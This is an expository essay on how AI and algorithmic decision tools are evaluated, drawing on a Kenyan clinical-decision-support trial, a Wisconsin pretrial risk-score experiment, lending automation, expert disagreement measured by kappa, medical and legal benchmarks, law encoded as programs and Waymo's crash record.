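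Those error rates don't measure effects on health. A physician who rates a visit has to rely heavily on the officer's notes, so if a tool prompts officers to write fuller notes, the ratings can improve even if the care stays the same. Even a real error may not affect the patient, since many infections clear up whatever the clinician prescribes.

A later trial measured patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI Consult group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval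 ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

The raw rates and the adjusted result point in opposite directions, probably because the trial randomised 103 clinicians rather than 9,691 patients, which left the two groups spread unevenly over the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% of the others. If patients there are more likely to have problems whoever treats them, the raw comparison is biased against the tool. The adjustment accounts for differences between clinics and clinicians, and the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool led to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

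Ratings of the officers' work improved clearly, as they had in the earlier study. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds that experts considered the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher with the tool, and the odds for the treatment plan were 71% higher. But the researchers found no clear differences in particular actions, such as prescribing antibiotics correctly or starting treatment for high blood pressure, though some of these comparisons involved few patients. The ratings may partly reflect better writing, or the tool may bring health benefits too small or too slow for this trial to detect.

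The research centre's announcement, NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), puts the ratings in its title and the lack of a significant change in patients' outcomes in its opening sentence. Both statements are accurate, but a reader who saw only the title could easily assume that patients did better.

The expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers fully followed only 20% of the alerts, partly followed 57% and ignored the rest. The panel thought 72% of these responses were unjustified. The trial therefore measured the effect of letting busy clinicians consult the tool, and a system whose advice they followed more closely might do better.

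Michigan Public (2026) describes an officer who heard an unusual sound in an infant's chest. She says she would have sent the child home without the tool, but it led her to refer the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Her account is consistent with the trial, because an average of five fewer failures per 1,000 doesn't rule out a few cases in which the tool mattered greatly. A child with an undetected heart defect might well have seemed fine for the 14 days that the trial measured.

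### A risk score for judges in Wisconsin

Soon after an arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether to release the person on a signature bond (a promise to return to court) or require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to score the risks of missing a court date and committing a new crime, and to flag a raised risk of violence. A formula turns the results into a recommendation.

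*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how the county randomised this advice from 2017 to 2019. Court staff gave the judge the scores and the recommendation only if the case number ended in an even digit. The judge always made the final decision, so the trial tested a judge advised by the score. The interim data cover 1,891 people, counting only each person's first arrest in the study.

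At first sight, the score made no difference. The judge gave signature bonds in 705 of 943 cases without it and 705 of 948 with it, or about 75% both times. But the judge did respond, as Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show by splitting the cases according to the recommendation:

| Recommendation | Judge agreed, without seeing it | Judge agreed, having seen it |
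|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 510 of 599 (85%) | 543 of 613 (89%) |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |

The judge became more lenient with people scored as low-risk and stricter with those scored as high-risk, and the two changes cancelled out. Overall agreement rose by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0.

Selective labels make it harder to establish whether the decisions got better, but random assignment avoids this problem without guesses about the people given cash bail. Suppose each group has 1,000 people. Without the score, the judge gives signature bonds to 750 people, of whom 150 commit a new crime and 600 don't. With the score, the judge also gives 750 bonds, but 140 of these people commit a new crime and 610 don't.

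Random assignment means that both groups contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. The judge gave signature bonds to 600 of them without the score and 610 with it, so the score spared ten people unnecessary cash bail, however many there are in total. By the same reasoning, the judge released ten fewer people who went on to commit a crime with the score than without it. This assumes that the score affects people's behaviour only through the choice of bond, which could be false if, for example, the score also led the judge to order closer monitoring.

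In the actual data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in accuracy. They also estimated what would have happened if the county had followed the recommendations automatically. No group in the trial received that treatment, so the data give only a range of possible results. Across that whole range, the score alone would have required cash bail from more people who didn't need it. The same was true of Llama 3, an older language model, when the researchers gave it the score's inputs.

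How bad this is depends on the relative weight of each kind of mistake. For missed court dates, the data favour the judge over the score if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who then fails to appear. Below that ratio, the data don't show which is better.

Imai and colleagues also found what they call suggestive evidence that the score made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men rated as risky. Women made up only about a fifth of the sample, and examining several subgroups will occasionally turn up a difference by chance.

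*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reported the final results. Among people with a high risk score for new crime (5 out of 6), 45% received signature bonds when the score was available and 58% when it wasn't. Yet across the whole trial, 28% of people committed a new crime when the score was available, compared with 27% when it wasn't. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't differ significantly either.

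Danser and colleagues conclude that the score "simply had no effect" on these outcomes, which is a little too strong. The interim cases were about 40% of those enrolled, so the full trial had roughly 4,700 cases. At that size, the one-percentage-point difference in new crime has a margin of error of about plus or minus 2.6 points. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but the trial can't rule out a small benefit or a small harm.

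They offer two tentative explanations. The score may have separated risky people from safe ones poorly in this county, since rates of missed court dates differed little between low and high scores. Bail itself may also have had little effect on what people did, in which case even a perfect prediction would not help much. By their estimate, only about 5% of people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If that share also applies to people with a score of 5, a 13-point shift between signature bonds and cash bail would change their rate of new crime by only 0.13 × 0.05, or about 0.7 of a percentage point.

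*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 cases from a sister trial in four Utah counties. Judges there were much harsher than the score, whereas in Dane County, Wisconsin, the score was the harsher of the two. The Utah judges required cash bail despite a recommendation of release in 52.7% of all cases decided without the score and 46.1% of all cases decided with it. The same instrument therefore made decisions more lenient overall in Utah but had no overall effect on severity in Dane County. The paper proposes replacing such scores with ones that also account for what would happen if the judge did intervene.

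### Lending decisions by people and equations

Lenders can randomise the decision itself more easily than courts can. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) studied a US car-loan company that randomly sent each application to human underwriters or an automated system, with equal probability. About 2 million applications led to 140,000 loans. The automated system's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate than the underwriters' loans. The trial tested the policy itself, because the system set the terms without a person's approval.

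The "machine" was a fairly simple equation that Jansen and colleagues say came from a regression. It used the same kind of information as the underwriters, who had company guidelines for sorting borrowers into risk tiers. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. The underwriters did worse than the machine on riskier and more complex loans, and the gap was larger at thresholds where their own incentives were likely to conflict with the company's. Some of the machine's advantage may therefore have come from its consistency or lack of incentives rather than from better prediction.

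Profit is also the lender's measure of success. *Rise of the Machines* reports that human underwriters charged significantly lower interest rates, so part of the extra profit probably came from borrowers paying more. A regulator concerned with affordable credit might judge the result less favourably.

The company randomised applications, but only about 7% of them became loans, and the underwriters' offers helped determine which ones. The machine's borrowers may therefore have differed from the humans'. Such a difference would be a real effect of using the machine, and it matters to the lender, but the difference in default rates doesn't show how the same borrower would have fared under each.

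*Credit Scoring vs. Expert Judgment* describes another experiment, in which a bank in Africa automated credit decisions at half its branches while loan officers continued to judge applications at the rest. Automation made the procedure much simpler, and loan quality didn't fall significantly, but the rejection rate was six percentage points higher at the automated branches.

Other experiments tested people who use a score. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) gave half of a large group of lenders a slider for adjusting a machine-generated credit score, and found evidence that this discretion helped. In *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, a bank gave credit scores to the committees that approve small-business loans, and lending became more profitable. Committee members also worked harder when they expected a score but did not yet have it. An experiment like this measures the effect of the whole arrangement,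 including how people behave when they expect a score, and that effect could fade as the score becomes routine.

### Rare harms and later versions

Small differences in rare outcomes require enormous trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in a rate from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

If 2% of patients suffer a treatment failure, detecting a reduction to 1.5% takes about 10,800 patients per group. The Kenyan trial had fewer than half as many and could reliably detect only a reduction of more than a third. Deaths and hospital admissions affected about 0.36% of patients in the group without the tool. Reducing that by a quarter, to 0.27%, would be a major achievement for a tool that costs four cents per patient, but detecting it would take about 61,000 patients per group. These sample sizes assume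 that patients are independent, and randomising by clinician increases them further. Agweyu and colleagues also cite simulations that put the required number above 100,000 patients, and the trial's organisers decided not to extend it.

Harms that the tool itself causes may be rarer still. Reviewers attributed none of the trial's serious adverse events to AI Consult. With 4,693 patients in the AI Consult group, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about one such event per 1,560 patients, assuming that reviewers would recognise one. At that rate, a clinic network with a million visits a year could still have more than 600.

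Systems also change faster than trials can evaluate them. Penda had already gone from fixed decision trees to a language model that clinicians had to consult, and then to one that checked every visit automatically. The trial used the May 2025 version of GPT-4o, and the journal published the results in June 2026. OpenAI reports that o3, a later model, scored twice as high as GPT-4o on HealthBench. A newer model might help patients more, or its more persuasive advice might lead officers to accept mistakes they would have caught before. Neither the benchmark scores nor the 2025 trial can show which would happen.

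The way people use a system can change even if the software doesn't. In Dane County, the judge saw the score in only half of cases. A judge who sees it every time might come to rely on it or stop reading it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the county's data to simulate judges with various biases and examines how these biases change the effect a trial measures.

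Fast feedback makes changes to a system easier to manage. If an update makes an insulin controller worse, users' sensors can show within days that their glucose is in the target range less of the time, and the maker can compare them with users who haven't updated yet. A county that revises its risk score has to wait months to see who commits a new crime, and it also needs another randomised comparison to learn whether the revision affected the outcome.

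## Expert agreement and attempts to write law as code

A trial compares policies on a countable outcome, such as missed court dates, but many professional decisions have no such outcome. Nothing that happens later shows whether three years was the right sentence for a burglary, because the answer depends on what the sentence was meant to achieve. Developers therefore rely on experts, either asking them for the right answer or having them grade the system's answer, and count agreement as success.

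When experts disagree, no system can agree with all of them. An 80% rate of agreement with expert verdicts may be close to the best possible rate or well below it, depending on how often the experts agree with each other. If the experts share a mistake, a system scores higher by making the same mistake.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two judges rule on the same 100 applications. Each approves 70, and they agree on 80: both approve 60 and both refuse 20. That sounds like strong agreement, but two judges who each approved 70% at random would also agree often, in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures agreement beyond that level:

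κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Here κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so these judges reach about half of the agreement that chance leaves open.

Raw agreement misleads most when one verdict is rare. If two judges each approve 95 of 100 applications and agree on 92, kappa is only 0.16. Each refuses five applicants, but they have only one refusal in common. An applicant who fears refusal would learn more from kappa than from the 92% agreement. However, kappa depends on the mix of cases, so values from different sets of cases are hard to compare.

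### How much professionals disagree

Austin and Williams (1977), in *A Survey of Judges' Responses to Simulated Legal Cases*, gave 47 judges written descriptions of the same five minor cases. For one burglary, the recommended sentences ranged from 30 days in jail with a $100 fine to five years in prison. In a marijuana case, some judges chose prison and others probation. In a larger study of US judges, summarised in Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, the average sentence was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years on average.

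These judges read summaries and had no real defendant in front of them. They also worked before the federal sentencing guidelines of 1987, when judges had very wide discretion, so the figures may overstate disagreement in courts with tighter rules.

Insurance companies have the same problem. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, draws on an audit in which an insurer's underwriters separately priced identical policies. The audit divided the difference between two randomly chosen underwriters' prices by the average of the two, as Kahneman explains in an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019). Prices of £1,000 and £1,760, for example, differ by 55%. The median difference between underwriters was 55%, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, and claims adjusters differed by 43%.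 Senior executives in various industries had expected about 10%. An interview in McKinsey Quarterly describes an investment firm where two analysts with the same data differed by 44% on average.

Underwriting has a delayed but fairly clear test that judging lacks, because insurers eventually learn from claims what their policies cost and judges have no equivalent record. Underwriting errors in opposite directions don't cancel out, since charging too little loses money on claims and charging too much loses customers.

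### What averaging can fix

The same burglar might get three years or five because one judge is inconsistent and would give three on Monday and five on Thursday, or because two judges apply different standards and one would always give three while the other would always give five.

Averaging judgments reduces inconsistency. If each judgment varies at random with a standard deviation of two years, the average of n independent judgments has a standard deviation of 2/√n years, or half a year for 16 judges.

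Suppose that half the judges put rehabilitation first and would give two years, while the other half put deterrence first and would give eight. The average is five years, which no judge recommended, and asking more judges would only make that estimate more precise. The average also depends on who is on the panel, and would be 6.2 years if 70% of the judges favoured deterrence. Using it would still treat similar defendants alike, which is a gain for people whose sentences would otherwise depend on which judge they got. But it would settle a dispute about the purpose of punishment without anyone having to defend the result.

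The direct way to separate the two is to give the same expert the same case twice, far enough apart that the expert has forgotten the first answer. Surveys that ask only once can still give a partial answer. In the data with the seven-year average, *Noise* reports a standard deviation of 3.4 years between judges on the same case. Differences in judges' overall severity had a standard deviation of 2.4 years. The remaining variation, which combines judges' particular views on certain cases with random variation, also had a standard deviation of 2.4 years. The squares add up (2.4² + 2.4² ≈ 3.4²), so about half the variance came from some judges being harsher overall than others. This half is mostly stable, because averaging a judge's sentences over many cases removes most of the random variation.

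*Sentence Decisionmaking*, based on interviews with 264 federal judges in 1979, likewise found that judges don't improvise each sentence. Settling specific legal disputes might not make sentences much more consistent, though. In a 1974 study of identical cases for the Federal Judicial Center, judges disagreed about how to treat some issues, but this had no noticeable effect on how much their sentences differed. A plausible explanation is that judges can agree on which facts make an offence worse and still start from very different sentences.

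### Benchmarks written by doctors, lawyers and financiers

Professional benchmarks for language models mostly break an expert's overall opinion into a rubric of weighted criteria. The best known in medicine is OpenAI's HealthBench, which Rahul Arora and colleagues published in 2025. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the benchmark's 5,000 health conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria apply to many.

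Physicians also graded model answers against the consensus criteria, which shows how far they agree with each other. The usual measure is macro-F1. For the verdict "met", F1 is twice the number of answers that both graders marked "met", divided by the total number of "met" marks they gave. Macro-F1 averages this with the same figure for "not met". The two judges with 100 applications would get 2 × 60/140 = 0.86 for approvals and 2 × 20/60 = 0.67 for refusals, which average 0.76. When both graders give each verdict equally often, the conversion to kappa is simple:

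κ = 2 × macro-F1 − 1.

*MeditronFO* (2026) reports a macro-F1 of 0.672 for physicians compared with other physicians and 0.698 for Gemma-4-31B, an open language model. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found 0.707 for GPT-4.1, HealthBench's original grader, on a sample of 3,000 answers. The rough conversion gives kappas of about 0.34, 0.40 and 0.41. The physicians therefore agreed with each other less than the two imaginary judges did, even though each physician only had to decide whether an answer met one written criterion.

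A model can agree with physicians more often than they agree with each other because its answers vary less at random, even if its medical judgment is no better. Suppose each physician independently gives the majority view 80% of the time. Two physicians then agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, while a model that always gives the majority view agrees with each of them 80% of the time.

Changing the grader can also change the score. *MeditronFO* tested gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, with a different grader from OpenAI's. On the consensus criteria, the model scored 6.4 points lower than in OpenAI's results. On the full benchmark, it scored higher with little reasoning than OpenAI had reported for it with a lot. No single correction could account for differences in both directions, so *MeditronFO* compares models only under one grader. OpenAI's 2025 scores of 60% for o3 and 32% for GPT-4o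 can therefore be compared with each other, but not directly with a newer model's score from a different grader.

HealthBench adds up points, so an answer can make up for a missed warning with several minor merits. *ClinConsensus*, a benchmark of 2,500 Chinese clinical cases with 30 criteria each, gives credit only when an answer covers enough of the criteria. Padding an answer therefore helps less, though someone still has to choose the threshold. For grading, the benchmark pairs GPT-5.1 with a smaller grader that physicians supervised.

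*GAPS* (2025) makes the more basic objection that HealthBench's physicians wrote and weighted criteria without a transparent reason for ranking one above another. Its own method generates criteria from clinical guidelines and the evidence behind them, so a reader can trace each criterion to its source. This is a clear improvement where good guidelines exist. But when the evidence is thin, a guideline often records what a committee of experts agreed on, and criteria drawn from it still depend on which experts were chosen.

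In law and finance, the closest equivalent is PRBench, by Afra Feyza Akyürek and colleagues (2025). Its 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria (about 18 per task) come from 182 professionals with legal or financial qualifications or at least six years' experience, and other experts checked the criteria. In November 2025, the best of 20 models scored 0.39 on the hard finance tasks and 0.37 on the hard legal ones. Those models are now more than a year old, so the scores are better evidence of how demanding the rubrics are than of what current models can do.

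*ExecRubrics* (2026) notes that graders interpret vague criteria inconsistently. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists independence between criteria as one of a rubric's defining properties. In legal work, the criteria often depend on one another. If a memo applies Texas law to a lease governed by California law, its clear account of the notice period is useless to the client, but a checklist may still award points for it. A rubric can penalise such an error heavily if its writer anticipated it.

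### A model that followed precedent

A rubric at least states what its writers wanted, but researchers who compare a model directly with judges must first decide whether the judges are the standard.

In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Kloehn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal in a war crimes case. They varied whether a weak precedent favoured the defendant or the prosecution, and whether the defendant's personal traits, which were legally irrelevant, made him seem sympathetic. Precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the conviction differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that precedent would matter more. In their written reasons, the judges discussed precedent and policy but never mentioned the defendant's traits.

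In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the same case to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Precedent strongly affected its decisions but sympathy did not, as had been true of law students in the same experiment. They tried several prompts to make the model act more like the judges, without success.

The human half of this comparison is small, with about 16 judges on each side, so the 45-point difference has a margin of error of around 30 points, and even a sizeable effect of precedent could have gone unnoticed. *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022), a later experiment with 61 federal judges, found no evidence that sympathy mattered. The judges had to choose which state's law governed a car accident. Some were given a clear rule to apply the law of the place where the accident happened, and others a standard to apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship"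 to the case. Judges followed the law about 77% of the time under the rule and less than half the time under the standard (Klerman and Spamann, 2024). The evidence that judges don't always follow the law is therefore stronger than the evidence that sympathy is the reason.

Posner and his collaborators also gave this case to language models. The models applied the governing law without a mistake, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, which reports a lecture Posner gave in April 2026. A "mistake" here means any departure from the law, which is a fair description under the clear rule. Under the standard, however, a judge who departs from the obvious reading may be using discretion that the standard deliberately grants.

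The argument for calling the model a success is that courts promise to treat people alike whether or not they are likeable, and that precedent lets people predict how a court will rule. The judges' silence about the defendant strengthens this argument. If sympathy did change their decisions, the losing side could not challenge it, because the judges never mentioned it in their reasons.

Posner is more doubtful, noting that law students also apply rules rigidly and asking whether anyone would want them as judges. Experienced judges may have learned when a rule gives a bad result, and the precedent in this experiment was weak, so giving it less weight was legally defensible. Resemblance to students is a weak argument by itself, though, since the students may have been right. Posner and Saran suggest that the answer may depend less on progress in AI than on disputes about the nature of law that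 scholars have not resolved in centuries.

Engineers would recognise this as a validation problem. The model passes if the specification is "follow precedent" but fails if it is "decide as experienced judges do". No one can determine which specification is right by collecting more of the model's decisions.

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) shows how much a model's legal decisions depend on its instructions. The study compared three language models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, over about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the rules when told to decide justly, while people balanced the two. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would do, made them somewhat less rigid, which the prompts in *Judge AI* had failed to do. The models date from 2024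 and 2025, and newer ones may balance better. But a court that wants balance would still have to specify how much weight to give each side, which judges have never had to write down.

The models also varied much less than people did. Less random variation is usually good, but if thousands of courts used one model, its misreading of a statute would affect every case involving that statute. With human judges, a losing party can sometimes point to another court that ruled the other way, and a higher court can then choose between the two rulings. Using several models would restore some of that variety, but someone would have to choose which model to use. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner calls that choice an exercise of legal judgment when discussing the old debate over whether a contract is a promise to perform or an option to pay damages instead.

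### Tax and benefit rules as programs

Some statutes leave little to judgment because they describe a calculation, so lawyers and programmers can write the contract as a program. Catala, a programming language that Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko presented in 2021, is designed for this work. In a Catala program, each passage of law is followed by its code, so that a lawyer and a programmer can check them together.

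Statutes usually state a general rule and put the exceptions somewhere else, sometimes many pages later. Ordinary programs need all the conditions in one place, so a programmer has to rearrange the law, and a later amendment may affect code in several places. Catala keeps the structure of the statute. For each quantity, a program does the following:

1. It checks all the exceptions.
2. If exactly one applies, it uses that exception's result.
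3. If two or more apply and the law gives neither priority, it stops and reports a conflict.
4. If none applies, it uses the general rule, provided that the rule's own conditions hold.

The Catala team tried this on section 121 of the US tax code, which covers the sale of a main home. A seller who owned and lived in the home for at least two of the previous five years can exclude up to $250,000 of profit from tax. An exception raises the limit to $500,000 for many married couples who file jointly. On a profit of $400,000, a single seller pays tax on $150,000 and a qualifying couple pays no tax. If a drafter added another exception with a different limit and forgot to specify which one takes precedence, the program would report the conflict when a case met both, whereas a caseworker with a spreadsheet might apply whichever exception came to mind.

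The team also encoded France's complicated family benefits and found a bug in the official implementation. They used a proof assistant to verify that the core steps of Catala's compiler, which turns the code into a runnable program, are correct. A lawyer still has to read the code next to the statute to judge whether it means what the legislature meant.

Section 121 also requires deciding whether a house was the seller's "principal residence", which the program cannot calculate. Under the tax regulations, the answer for a person who splits the year between two homes depends on the circumstances, including where the person works and which address appears on their tax returns. Somebody has to weigh these circumstances and give the program the answer as an input.

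### When separate teams encode the same law

If a statute fully determined its own program, separate teams would produce programs that gave the same results. Experiments show that they often don't.

For *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute and asked 52 programmers, working separately, to write software that issued speeding tickets. This was about the simplest law they could have chosen, since both the car's speed and the limits were plain numbers. The programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit.

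Much of the range comes from choices that a speed limit leaves open. If a driver is over the limit for ten minutes and the sensor takes a reading every second, a program could count one offence or 600. A programmer also has to decide whether to ignore a driver who briefly exceeds the limit by one mile per hour, as a police officer would. One group of programmers received a detailed specification that a lawyer had reviewed, and their programs still differed, though by less.

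The programmers had no legal training. *Code-ifying the Law* (2024), by Nel Escher, Jeffrey Bilik and colleagues, tested whether adding legal experts helps. Fifteen teams turned a bankruptcy statute into software. Nine teams consisted of computer scientists, and six also included legal experts. Even with legal experts, most of the tools gave incorrect legal advice and applied standards that were too harsh. The lawyers and programmers often misunderstood each other. Participants also didn't notice the errors in their own tools, so a team's confidence in its program is poor evidence that the program is right.

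Legal training for the coders helps more but doesn't eliminate disagreement. In *Encoding Legislation* (2023), Alice Witt, Anna Huggins and colleagues had legally trained people encode parts of Australia's Copyright Act. Checks on how they wrote the code made their versions much more alike. Some disagreements remained because the Act was ambiguous, and the coders needed legal research to resolve them.

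Two teams can apply these findings by encoding a statute separately and running both programs on thousands of invented cases. Each case where the results differ reveals either a bug or a gap in the law, and a lawyer can decide which. This won't reveal a misreading that both teams share, but it is much faster than waiting for a claimant to find the problem.

Other designers leave the statute as text and check how a language model uses it. *LabourCrew* (Faria, Moin and colleagues, 2026) divides Bangladesh's labour law into linked passages, so a search that finds a rule can follow a link to its proviso (a clause that limits the rule). One model argues for the worker and another for the employer, and neither can cite a passage outside the retrieved set. Each claim gets a trust score based mainly on whether the cited passage exists and is quoted word for word. The system withholds claims that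 score below a threshold.

The designers set that threshold using n claims that already have correct labels. To keep the expected rate of wrongly accepted claims at or below α, they choose the lowest threshold for which

(n × R + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where R is the rate of wrongly accepted claims in the labelled set. With 100 labelled claims and a target of 10%, R can be at most 9.1%. In testing, the rate was 8.1%. The guarantee assumes that future claims resemble the labelled ones, which an amendment to the law could change overnight. A claim can also quote the right section perfectly and draw the wrong conclusion from it, so an exact quotation is much easier to check than a sound argument.

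### "Reasonable" and other open terms

Many legal duties can't be reduced to a calculation because they depend on words such as "reasonable", "due care" or "good faith". Philosophers call such terms open-textured, meaning that they have clear cases but no definition settles every future one. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's standard example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers a family car, but it is much less clear whether it covers a bicycle, a toy car or an ambulance on its way to a collapsed jogger.

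If a contract's guarantee includes the word "reasonable", nobody can list in advance which histories meet the guarantee, and courts decide case by case. A legislature could replace the word with a number, as it does when it sets a speed limit instead of requiring drivers to go at a safe speed. The rule is then easy to check but sometimes wrong. A limit of 50 km/h, for example, is too high on ice and needlessly low on an empty road at noon.

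Vague wording doesn't always lead to more disagreement. Cox (2020), in *Fractured Justice*, found that judges deciding pretrial disputes agreed more under the vaguest standards than under tests with several factors or even a presumed outcome. The disputes differed, so some may have been easier. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a longer specification is clearer, since judges can weigh each factor in a test differently. In Klerman and Spamann's experiment, by contrast, more judges followed the law under a rule than under a standard. The two results are compatible if a single clear rule narrows judges' choices and a list of factors doesn't.

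Another proposal is to predict how people would apply the word. In *The Silicon Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) examines whether language models can predict ordinary people's judgments of reasonableness. Critics accuse judges of relying on the intuitions of an elite, and surveys are too expensive for most litigants, so a cheap and accurate prediction would be useful evidence. But it would only be evidence of what people think, and a court might still call texting at the wheel unreasonable in a town where most drivers do it and see nothing wrong with it. Pruss and Allen add that using a language model to find a legal term's ordinary meaning also requires discretion. Someone has to choose the model, the wording of the question and how much of the context to include.

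### Appeal and reasons as part of the contract

When nobody can specify the right decision in advance, a contract can still specify how the decision-maker must reach it and what happens if someone objects. A benefits office's contract might guarantee that every refusal names the rule and the facts behind it, that the claimant can see and correct those facts, and that a person with power to reverse the decision hears any appeal within 30 days. An auditor can check each guarantee in an ordinary case file, even if people disagree about whether the refusal was right.

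Some legal scholars think reasons are part of what makes a judgment valid. Afrouzi, in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that even an AI system that accurately predicted a good judge's decisions would be unfit to judge, because its output would come from correlations in legal texts and not from the kind of rationale a valid decision needs. On this view, perfect agreement with judges would not show that a system is fit to judge. Someone who cares mainly about outcomes will find this unconvincing, because the same decisions would have the same effects on the people being judged.

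Posner's more practical objection is that a model writes plausible legal arguments, but it isn't clear that they produced its decision. The war crimes experiment suggests that human judges have the same problem, since their reasons left out the trait that seemed to sway them. Stated reasons are still useful when they are incomplete, because a claimant can show that the cited rule doesn't apply or that the income figure is wrong, and an appeal court can reverse the decision on that ground, whatever caused it. But a decision caused by a hidden bias can come with reasons that pass this test, so the office also needs comparisons across many cases, such as rerunning decisions with only the claimant's name changed.

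*AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, 2026) considers an arrangement in which a model helps draft the opinion while the judge keeps control of the decision and responsibility for it. This keeps someone answerable, provided the judge reconsiders the draft, which a judge with many drafts to sign and little time may not do. Posner would keep a person even for a case so close that either result is defensible: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

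Appeals give incomplete feedback because they come only from people who object. Suppose an office makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. If 20 people appeal and 15 win, the appeals reveal only 15 errors, a rate of 1.5% when the true rate is 10%. People who don't understand the calculation, or can't afford to challenge it, are missing from the record, as many were under Robodebt, Australia's automated scheme for recovering welfare payments. To find the errors that appeals miss, reviewers can re-examine a random sample of decisions, including those nobody challenged. In a sample of 200, they would expect to find about 20 errors, and could then look for similar ones among the remaining 800.

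## The record of systems in use

A system in daily use builds up a much longer record than any trial. Waymo (2026), the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in US cities, reports that its cars had travelled more than 220 million miles without a driver by the end of March 2026. Such a long record includes failures too rare to appear in a trial, and it can show a system getting worse after a software update or a change in its surroundings. But a count of failures doesn't show what caused them, so somebody has to go through the logs. The count also doesn't show whether the system is safer than the people it replaces, unless both worked in similar conditions.

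Suppose human drivers have 2 crashes per million miles by day and 8 at night, and a taxi fleet has half as many in each period, 1 and 4. If the human drivers do 10% of their miles at night and the fleet does 80%, the drivers average 2.6 crashes per million miles and the fleet averages 3.4. The fleet then looks more dangerous overall, even though its crash rate is lower both by day and at night.

The table shows what held or failed in six cases. The last two involve ordinary programs with no learned parts.

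| System | Contract | Feedback | Power to act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's taxis | Clear traffic rules, but the software ranked two of its own rules wrongly | Prompt for violations, slower for serious crashes | Strong, though one fix fell short |
| X-62A test aircraft | Over 200 explicit flight limits | Immediate | Strong: automatic limits and a safety pilot |
| Google's scheduling rule | Clear: waste less computing capacity | Prompt | Strong |
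| Epic sepsis model | Disputed definition of sepsis | Altered by treatment | Left to each hospital |
| Knight Capital (not learned) | A position limit existed | Visible within minutes | Missing |
| Robodebt (not learned) | Explicit, but misstated the law | Early rulings changed only single cases | Available but unused for years |

### Waymo's crashes and human drivers' crashes

In the latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues counted crashes over 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025. As a benchmark, they estimated how often human drivers would have crashed at the places and times that Waymo drove, using 2023 crash records from the counties around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin and hourly traffic data.

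| Crashes involving | Waymo's rate compared with the benchmark | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% lower | 77% to 88% lower |
| An airbag deployment | 86% lower | 80% to 93% lower |
| A serious or fatal injury | 90% lower | 78% to 100% lower |

The matching made a large difference. People who drove where and when Waymo does would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average driver. The 82% reduction would shrink to between 69% and 75% if measured against the average driver.

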